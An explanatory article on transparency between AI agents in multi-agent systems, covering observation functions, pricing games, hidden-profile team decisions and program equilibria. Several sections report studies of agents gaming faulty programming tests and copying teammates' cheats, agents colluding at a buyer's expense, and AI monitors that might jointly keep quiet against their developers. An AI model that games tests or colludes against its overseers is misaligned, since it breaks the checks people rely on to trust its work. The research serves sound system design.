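# How Much AI Agents in a Multi-Agent System Should See of One Another

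## What it means for agents to see one another

Transparency between agents is how much each AI agent in a shared system can see of the others' actions, messages, plans, code or identity. For example, suppose three bicycle makers buy brakes from the same four suppliers, and each of the seven firms uses an AI agent to ask for quotes, haggle and place orders on an online platform. The platform's operator has to decide what each agent can see. The makers' agents will know when a quote is too high if they can see what the other makers paid. But if the suppliers' agents can see the same prices, each will know at once when a rival has cut its price, and price cuts may stop being worthwhile.

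AI agents from the software company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers on behalf of the retailer Walmart, although people still speak for the suppliers. This example comes from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. The study uses "AI agent" to mean a large language model (a program that generates text) together with software that runs it in a loop. The agent plans a step, acts with the tools it has, observes the result and starts again. A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. Direct messages, a shared file or a price list can link them. At the observing step, an agent takes in whatever it can see of the others and uses it to plan its next step. Verbs such as "negotiate" and "collude" describe how agents behave,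 without implying human-like intent.

Much of the writing on transparency in AI is about explaining AI systems to people, not to other agents. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people who build multi-agent systems at a large technology company. The builders asked for things like logs for finding bugs, plain statements of what a system cannot do, and audit trails, all of which serve developers, users or regulators. Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, treat transparency between agents separately from transparency towards humans. They also distinguish between having information, understanding it, and receiving reasons. These distinctions apply between machines too. For example, an agent could have a rival's complete source code and still fail to predict what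 the rival will do.

### Five choices

Woodgate and colleagues sort transparency along four dimensions: the observer's standpoint, the system's inner workings, time, and the parties involved. Someone building a platform has five settings to decide: what agents see, who sees it, when they see it, how detailed it is, and whether anyone has checked it.

An agent may be able to see another agent's actions (a quote, an order), messages, written reasoning, code and identity. On the brake platform, a maker's agent can learn the going rate from a list of completed orders. A supplier's agent that could read the maker's reasoning would learn far more, including the maker's reservation price, the worst price at which it would still agree to trade. The supplier's agent could then quote just below that price and keep nearly all the gain from the deal. A supplier's agent that knows its customer's identity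 can turn away a firm that never pays, but it can also charge more to a firm in a hurry. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) cites an experiment by Del Giudice and colleagues in which agents cooperated significantly less once they knew which AI model each peer ran on.

An agent's activity may be visible to the other agents, an overseer or the public. Peer visibility is what the agents in a system can see of one another. Overseer visibility is what a supervising person, program or authority can see of them. The two need not match. For example, the platform's staff could read every quote to look for price-fixing while each supplier's agent sees only its own. Publication reaches a wider audience than either. A public price list helps makers who have never used the platform, but it also shows every supplier the listed prices.

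Whether sharing a fact does harm or good can depend on when it is shared. If the suppliers' agents learn that a maker is about to order 10,000 brakes, they can raise their quotes before the order arrives. If the order is disclosed a month later, the maker loses nothing and other buyers can still compare its price with their own. Some human markets delay disclosure for this reason. Dark pools do not display orders to buy or sell shares before matching them, and sealed-bid auctions keep each bid from rival bidders until the auction closes.

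A system can show agents anything from every quote, with the supplier's name attached, to only a weekly average price. An average of $42 shows a maker's agent that $50 is too much, without revealing to a supplier's agent which of its three rivals has cut its price. The supplier's agent therefore has no particular rival to retaliate against. An average hides less as the group shrinks. If there are only two suppliers and they sell equal amounts, each can work out the other's exact price by doubling the average and subtracting its own.

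Verification matters because agents can send false messages. A supplier's agent may falsely claim that only 500 brakes remain, or that another maker has offered more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the economist George Akerlof's example of a used car. The seller of a good car wants the buyer to know its condition, but the buyer cannot take the seller's word for it, so the sale may fall through even though both would have gained. Letting agents say more does not solve this. The platform could check the stock figure against the supplier's records, or let an agent prove one narrow fact, as in Reid and colleagues' example of an agent that certifies it has enough funds without revealing its balance.

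### The observation function

Formally, the state of the system, *s*, is a complete description of the platform at one moment, including every quote, message, stock level and set of instructions, and the record of everything so far. Each agent *i* has an observation function, *Oᵢ*, which takes the state and returns what that agent sees, *Oᵢ(s)*. An agent has full observability if its function returns the whole state, and sees nothing useful if the function returns the same thing for every state. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same idea as the information available to agent *i* at state *s*.

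An agent's view of other agents matters because it determines which states the agent can tell apart. Suppose a supplier's agent sees only the average of two rivals' quotes. In one state the rivals quote $40 and $44, and in another both quote $42. The average is $42 in both states, so the agent has no basis for acting differently in them, however capable it is.

All five choices concern these functions. Content and detail determine what a function returns, and audience determines whose function returns it. Because the state includes the past, a delay is a function that leaves out recent entries. An unverified claim gives the agent only a message about the stock level, while a verified one gives it information about the stock level itself. Hammond and colleagues cite early work by Foxabbott and colleagues that treats agents' observations, along with their actions and rewards, as something a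 designer can alter to prevent collusion, although so far only in toy games.

### Whose interests, and what can go wrong

Whether an observation function helps depends on the agents' goals. In a common-interest setting, all agents want the same outcome. Under Hammond and colleagues' strict definition, two agents that win or lose a prize as a team qualify, but two that each want the prize for themselves do not. In a strictly competitive, or constant-sum, setting, the agents' payoffs always add up to the same total, so whatever one agent gains by seeing more, the others lose.

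Most real dealings are mixed-motive, meaning the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A manufacturer's agent and a supplier's agent both gain from a deal at any price between their reservation prices, but each dollar off the price benefits the manufacturer at the supplier's expense. Hao and colleagues write an agent's payoff in such a setting as α times its private payoff plus (1 − α) times a payoff shared by the whole group. When α is zero for every agent, the setting becomes common-interest.

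Game theorists predict what agents with separate interests will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In symbols, *Uᵢ(σᵢ\*, σ₋ᵢ\*) ≥ Uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ\*)* for every agent *i* and every alternative strategy *σᵢ*, where *Uᵢ* is agent *i*'s expected payoff, *σ₋ᵢ* is the other agents' strategies, and the star marks the equilibrium.

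Made-up numbers show how this works. Two suppliers can each make a crate of brakes for $80 and quote either $100 or $95. A maker wants ten crates, buys from the cheaper supplier and splits the order if the quotes are equal. The profits are:

| | Supplier B quotes $100 | Supplier B quotes $95 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A quotes $100 | A $100, B $100 | A $0, B $150 |
| Supplier A quotes $95 | A $150, B $0 | A $75, B $75 |

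Each supplier earns more by quoting $95, whatever the other does. Both quoting $95 is therefore the only equilibrium, although both would earn more if they both quoted $100. This outcome is good for the maker, but it depends on the suppliers competing only once and neither seeing the other's quote. A strategy is a rule that maps what an agent sees to what it does, so changing the observation functions changes which strategies are possible and can change the equilibria. Over repeated orders, an agent can follow the rule "quote $100 for as long as the other does" only if it sees its rival's last quote.

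Hammond and colleagues name three ways a multi-agent system can fail. One is miscoordination, in which agents share a goal but fail to act together. In the team's experiment, two language models chose actions for cars making way for an emergency vehicle. One model had been trained on the American convention of pulling to the right, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

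Conflict, in a broad sense, is any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could be better for one agent without being worse for any other. It includes wars and lawsuits, as well as cases where a maker and a supplier fail to make a deal that both wanted. In a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, groups of language-model agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the best model, the resource survived in only 54% of cases.

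Collusion is cooperation between agents at the expense of a third party or of the system's purpose. In the table, collusion is the top-left cell, where both suppliers quote $100 and the maker pays. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which come from the agents' incentives and may get worse as agents become more capable.

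### Who gets to choose

Some designers cannot set all the observation functions. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum set of common rules that bind any two interacting agents. Under what they call singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. For example, a bicycle maker that runs a purchasing agent at each of its three factories can open or close any channel between the agents and read all their logs.

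The brake platform falls under federated governance, where several organisations deploy agents under shared rules. The operator controls what passes through the platform, but a maker cannot inspect the internals of a supplier's agent, and each firm keeps its logs to itself unless the agreement says otherwise. Open environments, such as the public internet, have no common authority. Nobody can require disclosure and an agent can seldom check what it receives, so Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as a possible adversary. When they consulted industry in mid-2026, they found few organisations that deliberately connected several agents. That is probably one reason so much of the evidence on how agents use what they see of one another comes from simulations.

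### The trade-off

Visibility lets agents with a common goal coordinate, and it lets peers and overseers notice misconduct. It also allows exploitation, in which an agent uses what it sees of another to gain at the other's expense, and it lets rivals collude. Woodgate and colleagues warn that giving more information to more agents can help each pursue its own ends more efficiently and leave the overall outcome worse. On the brake platform, a feed of recent prices would protect the makers from overpaying but also help the suppliers keep prices up.

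Visibility can cause trouble even among teammates. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave teams of AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass, and let the agents read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But openness could also reduce cheating. In another of the experiments, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. Warnings were much less effective once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents still cheating, versus 20% when the cheat had no label. Responses also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

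Baltaji and Varshney tested disclosure among agents whose interests diverge, in 4,320 games of 15 rounds each. Five agents could each put points into a common pot. Every point contributed returned between 0.3 and 0.7 of a point to each of the five, so contributing raised the group's total but lowered the contributor's own score. A leader could fine members, and in most of the games members could offer the leader payments. With disclosure, all the agents saw each player's contributions, offers to the leader and fines from earlier rounds, along with the leader's answers to the offers. Notes attached to the payments stayed private.

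The researchers tested two AI models under three sets of instructions for the leader, making six combinations. When every member was free to choose its own conduct, disclosure raised group earnings significantly in one combination, by 9.1%, lowered them significantly in another, by 7.3%, and made no significant difference in the other four. When the researchers added a scripted member that gave nothing and offered the leader one point every round, disclosure lowered earnings in five of the six combinations, by between 4.5% and 15.2%. Baltaji and Varshney suggest that disclosure lowered earnings in the GPT-5.6 Luna groups by exposing other agents' corrupt conduct and the leaders' failure to maintain cooperation. In the Claude Haiku 5.5 groups, they suggest, seeing a free rider may have been enough to lower earnings, even when the leader punished it. Their design cannot separate the effect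 of seeing peers' conduct from that of seeing the leader's decisions, because the agents always saw both together.

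## Sharing information within a team of agents

Openness should be easiest when all the agents want the same outcome, because none of them gains by hiding anything. Suppose a hospital has four AI agents choose a scanner supplier, and all four succeed or fail together. Extra information couldn't hurt this team if its agents reasoned perfectly, because they would ignore whatever was useless. But real agents have to notice which of their facts matter, send them, understand what they receive and combine it all into a decision. Researchers have found failures at each of these steps, and have also found that extra information can make a team's work worse even when no agent has a reason to misuse it.

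### A hidden profile

Psychologists call a group decision a hidden profile when the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option, and the facts that reveal the right one are scattered among the members. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, wrote one about a hospital that must choose between Brightline, Hallum and Ostrava. Price, electrical safety and repair speed count equally. Each relevant fact adds a point to a supplier's score or takes one away. One way to divide the relevant facts among the agents is:

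| Who knows it | Fact | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| All four agents | Hallum passed every electrical safety inspection | Hallum +1 |
| All four agents | Hallum's engineers reached 90% of repair callouts within two hours | Hallum +1 |
| All four agents | One batch of Ostrava's scanners failed a leakage test | Ostrava −1 |
| Agent 1 | Ostrava's price is about 8% below the other bids | Ostrava +1 |
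| Agent 1 | Ostrava's engineers reach any ward within four hours | Ostrava +1 |
| Agent 2 | Ostrava passed every leakage test in its last audit | Ostrava +1 |
| Agent 3 | Hallum took nine days to answer urgent repair callouts | Hallum −1 |
| Agent 4 | Hallum's invoices rose by 11% after the first year | Hallum −1 |

On the shared facts alone, Hallum scores 2, Brightline 0 and Ostrava −1. No agent's own private facts are enough to change its preference. Even agent 1, which knows two good things about Ostrava, has Hallum ahead by 2 to 1. But with all eight facts, Ostrava scores 2 and the others score 0. Ostrava starts three points behind Hallum, and each private fact moves the comparison one point towards Ostrava. The team therefore needs at least four of the five private facts to get the answer right. If the agents open by comparing preferences, they will find that they all agree on Hallum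 and may see no reason to continue.

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested 15 language models on 65 hidden-profile tasks without telling the agents that their information differed. Teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. People had the same trouble, though less severely. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% in teams and 73.3% with all the facts. Larger teams did worse. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the researchers had only five to seven tasks for most group sizes.

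Newer models still have this problem. When Imel and colleagues ran the 65 tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the majority vote was right in 24.6% of discussions, but the same model got 89.7% right when it had every fact.

### From a private fact to a joint decision

An agent has to notice that a fact matters before it can share it. To separate this step from the rest, *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses decision problems built from contracts, financial filings, medical papers and software. Each problem has a minimal set of key facts, which settle the answer only if none is missing. The paper tests eight language models on problems from 12 collections of documents.

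A single model with all the key facts did best. Dividing the same facts among a team, with a coordinator that questioned one member at a time and then decided, lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points on average. The rate fell by a further 19.9 points when the members had to find their facts in source documents. In one payroll-tax problem, for example, a member had to spot a $5,012 payment in an excerpt and realise that the team needed it. Failures to send facts explain only part of the 22.9-point drop, because the coordinator also had to decide from other agents' messages instead of the facts themselves.

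Agents' failure to share what they know seems to be the main obstacle in hidden profiles. When Li and colleagues had a program add everything each agent knew to its opening message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 of their tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, so the model could evidently combine the facts once it had them. Instructing agents to share everything was much less effective, and accuracy reached only 46.7% on three tasks. In the DeepSeek discussions, Imel and colleagues found that agents stated private facts in full only 1.7% of the time, although the text-matching check may have missed paraphrases.

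An agent will struggle to choose what to send if it doesn't know what the other agent needs. Chu and Shen (2026, *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*) gave one agent a table of yes-or-no repair decisions and another agent the error code to look up. If the table has *K* entries and its holder doesn't know the code, it must send roughly *K* bits to be sure of including the right entry. If the other agent asks first, the question takes log₂ *K* bits and the answer takes one. For 64 entries, that is 7 bits instead of about 64. With messages limited to 64 tokens (word fragments), asking first gave the right answer in all 100 cases, while sending as much of the table as would fit gave it in 74. The advantage disappeared when a program compressed the whole table to fit in one message.

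Questions can also be too narrow. In TeamGym's finance problems, letting members speak in turn worked better than having a coordinator question them. Speaking in turn led by 17.8 points when each member held one key fact, and by 31.4 points when one member held all but one of the key facts. The coordinator tended to ask that member about a single topic and get only part of what it knew. When Park and colleagues replaced the questions with a plain invitation to contribute, the gap no longer widened when one member held most of the facts.

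Some message formats lose the necessary information even if every agent reports honestly. Suppose one agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. If each reports only its estimate of the chance that they match, both will truthfully say 50%, whatever they have seen. Reporting the connector types would settle the question. Chu and Shen measure this loss as

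*Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)*

where *Y* is the outcome, *S* is what all the agents know, *P* is their probability reports, *U* is their private observations, and *H* is the uncertainty that remains about *Y*. For the connectors, *Δ* is one bit, which is all the uncertainty there was. In 60 cases involving connectors, capacities and temperatures, combining probability reports gave 44 correct answers, while forwarding the specifications gave 60. Probability reports do work for some problems. When three sensors give independent readings of a machine's state, a standard formula can combine the agents' estimates without losing anything. But a system in which agents see only one another's verdicts or confidence can discard the facts that would have resolved a disagreement.

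The receiving agent can still misread a complete message. When Chu and Shen sent a compressed table of 1,024 entries, Qwen3.5-27B found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when it had more room to reason. Shortening the messages therefore left the receiving agent with more reasoning to do.

Finally, agents can give the facts the wrong weight. Imel and colleagues listed all the facts from a discussion and labeled each with the agents who had stated it. Removing the labels raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy on hidden profiles from 72.8% to 97.2%. The labels had led the model to give more weight to facts that several agents stated, even though the researchers had simply given those facts to everyone. In the scanner example, four agents repeating Hallum's inspection record add no evidence beyond the record itself. However, removing the labels lowered a smaller Qwen model's accuracy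 by 10.6 points when the widely known facts were the useful ones. Showing how many agents support a claim makes sense if they checked it independently.

### Watching teammates work

Agents can also learn about their teammates by watching them. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave four language models tasks from research on human teams working remotely, and tested a live view of teammates in two of the tasks. The paper's overview says the baseline in both tasks includes this view, but the detailed set-up and the analysis of the results show that the visibility condition adds it.

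In one task, a guide with a route on its map directed a follower that had to draw it. The guide normally saw only the follower's messages, but in the visibility condition it could also watch the drawing. Route accuracy then rose from 0.52 to 0.98 for GPT-5.5, from 0.45 to 0.61 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.05 to 0.22 for Llama-4, but fell from 0.52 to 0.23 for Qwen3.6. When Chen and colleagues gave the models instructions based on theories of collaboration, Qwen3.6 did better with the drawing visible than without it, and Claude did about the same.

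The other task was a trading game in which agents made shapes and traded them to fill orders. A dashboard showed each agent the others' money, production and progress. With the dashboard and ordinary instructions, all four models accepted a larger share of trade offers, and GPT-5.5's share rose from 14% to 55%. Their earnings hardly changed, except that Claude's rose from 285 to 335. With the collaboration instructions, Claude's earnings instead fell from 305 to 258. The results table gives no margins of error, so some of these differences may be noise. The agents also didn't fully share a common interest, because each earned its own money. Still, the contrast between the tasks makes sense, because the drawing showed the guide exactly what to correct, while the dashboard showed agents that trades were possible but not which ones were worth making.

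### When more context hurts

Language models read shared material as part of the text they work from, and irrelevant or misleading material can affect their answers. Park and colleagues found a large effect in 44 tax problems where some team members held no key facts. When those members received source documents and everyone reported at once, the team succeeded in 21.2% of cases. Deleting the messages from those members and repeating only the final decision raised this to 68.9%. The agents that held the key facts had sent the same messages in both cases, so the harm came from the other messages the decision maker read. The experiment doesn't show whether those messages were distracting, contradictory or just too long.

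Shared work can also narrow the range of ideas a team considers. *When Context Hurts* (Vigraham, 2026) tested this on ten software design tasks. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4 agents worked on each task, and other teams then received some of the resulting material, ranging from full transcripts to finished code, before attempting the same task. The study measured the share of known design choices, such as which algorithm to use, that each team discussed.

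Showing teams extra material had opposite effects on different tasks. Teams designing a rate limiter, which caps how often users can call a service, normally went straight to one textbook solution and discussed only 3% of the choices. A transcript from an earlier team raised this to 59%, and a list of the ideas that team had rejected raised it to 70%. Even an unrelated document raised it to 39%. Teams designing a task queue also discussed more of the choices when given a list of them, but fewer when shown code.

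On most other tasks, the teams were already considering several approaches, and seeing earlier work tended to narrow them to one. Transcripts significantly reduced the range of discussion for a Kubernetes operator (a program that manages other software), a machine-learning pipeline, a database engine, a distributed scheduler and a video-streaming system. The Kubernetes teams went from discussing 48% of the choices to 26%. Finished code reduced the range for network congestion control and for the Kubernetes and machine-learning tasks. No material significantly changed the range for the other two tasks, a message broker and a cache.

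Vigraham calls this reversal a crossover effect and suggests testing a team without shared context first, to see whether it needs help. The evidence for that test depends heavily on one task. Across all ten tasks, the correlation between how widely teams explored unaided and how much the best material helped them was −0.82, but it weakens to about −0.23 without the rate limiter task. The study also measured how many options teams discussed, which doesn't show whether they would build a good system.

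Errors spread much as ideas do, when one agent builds on what another has said. Park and colleagues measured the effect by editing transcripts and having a model make the final decision again. Removing the places where later speakers had relied on an earlier error raised success by up to 7.6 points. Adding sound conclusions that combined several members' facts raised it by 5.7 to 17.7 points. In these tests, then, the benefit of sharing reasoning through earlier messages outweighed the harm from spreading mistakes.

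### How cheating spreads

The most detailed evidence on imitation of misconduct comes from Vaid, who ran 17 experiments with faulty programming tests on a total of 20,111 agents. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid instructed the agents to report any problem they couldn't solve, so they always had an honest option.

Some agents cheated before they had seen any other agent cheat. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, but in teams 33% cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the lone agents who read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who saw an empty record without the sentence.

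Seeing a cheat made other agents much more likely to cheat. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. To find out why, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

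Vaid discusses two explanations, and both probably contributed. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why the labels mattered so much. A cheat also shows them how to pass the faulty test, which every correct solution failed. This would explain why agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. If so, marking a cheat as rejected isn't enough when other agents can still read the code. Vaid didn't test removing the code, but recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

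The habit of cheating could carry over to new work. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat then cheated on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so starting with a new agent removed most of the effect.

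Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of other agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Not all of these agents were copying cheats. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none that saw an empty record. On the networks' second problem, none of the other agents cheated, so the spread also depended on the task.

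Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in the networks too, to 12%, compared with 30% without them. In a smaller test with one cheater and no acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But an honest agent's explanation for giving up made almost no difference when it appeared in the record beside the agent's code rather than in the team chat.

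All of these tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Which models are most likely to copy may also depend on the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's tests. But in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats in up to 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 almost never did.

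### Sharing everything, sharing summaries or working apart

Li and colleagues compared several ways of sharing on the same 18 hidden profiles:

| Design | GPT-4.1 correct | Gemini 2.5 Flash correct |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with an agent that summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two facts and an objection to the leading option, then all decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
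| Each agent's opening message contains everything it knows | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Sharing everything worked best here, but each agent had only a short list of facts, nearly all of them useful to the decision. If an agent starts with a 200-page contract, posting all of it would bring back the problems of noticing and overload. The short exchange of facts and objections is more practical in such cases, and agents are also asked to question the leading option before they settle on it. Assigning an agent to argue against the others is less dependable. On three of the tasks, one dissenting agent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

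A summary helps only if the important facts came up in the discussion. Imel and colleagues gave a final decision maker the full transcripts of ordinary discussions, and all three models they tested did worse than with no notes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right 25.6% of the time with the transcript and 35.9% without it. The transcripts mostly repeated the misleading shared facts.

Even when every fact has come up, a summary can omit the ones the team needs. Imel and colleagues scripted discussions that included all the facts and asked models to shorten them to about 60% of their length. Across different ways of dividing the facts among agents, Qwen2.5-7B was right 72.0% of the time with a summary and 73.1% with the full discussion, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 72.6% with the full discussion to 58.7% with a summary. A simple rule that kept the most relevant facts worked well on average but poorly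 on hidden profiles, because the misleading facts are relevant too. Another simple rule, which kept the facts that the fewest agents had mentioned, gave about 97% accuracy on hidden profiles but between 18% and 40% when the misleading facts were the private ones, and a designer rarely knows in advance which kind of problem the team faces.

Tight limits on message length can also hurt performance. On legal problems in TeamGym, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens increased GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, but raising it to 256 brought no further gain.

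Agents that are kept apart stay independent and can't copy one another's cheats, but they also can't correct one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using equal computing budgets. Teams whose members worked separately and then merged their results multiplied errors by a factor of 17.2. A coordinator that checked the work before merging it limited this to a factor of 4.4.

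Whether a team outperformed a single agent depended on the task. The team's performance ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis, which a coordinator could divide into separate parts, to 70.0% worse on planning problems where each step depended on the one before. One agent that sees everything may be the best design for that kind of problem.

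## Reading another agent's code or strategy

Agents with separate interests often gain by keeping secrets from one another. The most far-reaching way to end that secrecy is to let each agent read the program that will choose the other's action. Suppose the two brake suppliers in the earlier pricing table each submit a quoting program to the platform, and each program receives the other's source code before it quotes. A program can then follow the rule "quote $100 if the other program will also quote $100", which it couldn't do without seeing the code. Rules like this can sustain cooperation even if the suppliers deal with each other only once.

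### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

Most research on code-reading uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A 2, B 2 | A −1, B 3 |
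| A defects | A 3, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

As in the suppliers' pricing table, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If B cooperates, A earns 3 by defecting instead of 2, and if B defects, A earns 0 instead of losing 1. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and each player gets 0, though each would get 2 if both cooperated.

The suppliers cooperate by quoting $100 and defect by quoting $95. "Cooperation" here means only that the two players help each other, and it may harm someone else.

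### Choosing a program instead of an action

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's code and then cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this program-choosing game.

One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each earns 2. If one player switches to a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect, because no program can earn more than 0 against an opponent that always defects.

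CliqueBot breaks easily. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that if one player adds a comment to the code, the texts no longer match and both copies defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study a more robust approach, in which a program runs the opponent's code to see what it does. The program then treats opponents that act alike the same way, even if their code differs. But if each program simulates the other, the simulations can go on forever. One fix is to give each program a small random chance of cooperating without running the other, so that the simulations eventually stop.

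Another approach is to look for a proof. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one within a set length, and otherwise defects. It isn't obvious what happens when DupocBot meets its own copy, since each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. The argument that they cooperate goes like this:

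1. Let P be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy".
2. If P had a short enough proof, both copies would find it and cooperate, so P would be true.
3. The proof system can carry out step 2 for itself, so it can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that any statement for which the system can prove this also has a proof.
5. P therefore has a proof. Both copies find it and cooperate.

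Löb's theorem is closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains. The version needed here also accounts for the length of proofs. It guarantees that the copies cooperate once the search limit is large enough, but gives no figure for that limit. Duclaux and colleagues checked the whole argument by computer, using a formalisation of about 159,000 lines written mostly by AI agents.

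No opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and the proof system proves only true statements. It therefore never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so no opponent can earn 3 against it. A player facing DupocBot can earn at most 2, which it already gets by submitting DupocBot, so two copies of DupocBot form a program equilibrium.

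In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Bárász, Christiano and colleagues proved the cooperation result for an earlier version called FairBot. They also showed that copies written in different programming languages can cooperate. However, FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, when it could earn 3 by defecting. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which defects against unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. To do this, PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system than FairBot for part of its reasoning. When Duclaux and colleagues instead limited the length of PrudentBot's proofs, they could not settle whether it cooperates even with its own copy.

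Reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any achievable payoffs that leave each player with at least what it could secure for itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can secure 0, so the possible outcomes range from mutual defection to full cooperation and include deals in which one player gains more than the other.

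### Cooperation at someone else's expense

DupocBot's code doesn't refer to who benefits when it cooperates, so the same program could help two firms share a warehouse fairly or fix prices. If the two suppliers both submit DupocBot and define "cooperate" as "quote $100", both will quote $100 for a single order of ten crates. The maker then pays $50 more than if the suppliers had competed.

Sellers already make simpler conditional promises, which can keep prices high even when they sound good for buyers. If a supplier publicly promises to match any lower quote, a rival that cuts its price wins no customers from that supplier and earns less on each sale. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites work from 1986 showing that such promises can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice, whatever the others do.

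Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI agents that check one another's work. Each may be tempted to report the other, but if their goals conflict with their developers', both may do better by keeping quiet. Mutual cooperation in this Prisoner's Dilemma is collusion against the people who set up the check, so a designer would want to know how little the agents must see of each other before cooperation breaks down.

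### Seeing only part of a program

Duclaux and colleagues use a transparency map, *τ*, which turns the opponent's actual program into a belief that gives a probability to each program the opponent might be running. For example, a supplier's agent might learn only that its rival is equally likely to be running a program that matches prices or one that always undercuts. Under full transparency, the belief gives the true program a probability of 1. With no transparency, every program produces the same belief. The designer chooses the map, much as the platform operator chooses an observation function.

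Some information makes no difference to the possible outcomes. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always switch to a program that takes any action it chooses but looks the same to the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program equilibria in which players don't pick their programs at random have exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

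Suppose two programs cooperate and each player earns 2. One player could switch to a program that defects but looks the same. The opponent's program would receive the same belief as before and still cooperate, so the player who switched would earn 3. Mutual cooperation therefore can't be an equilibrium.

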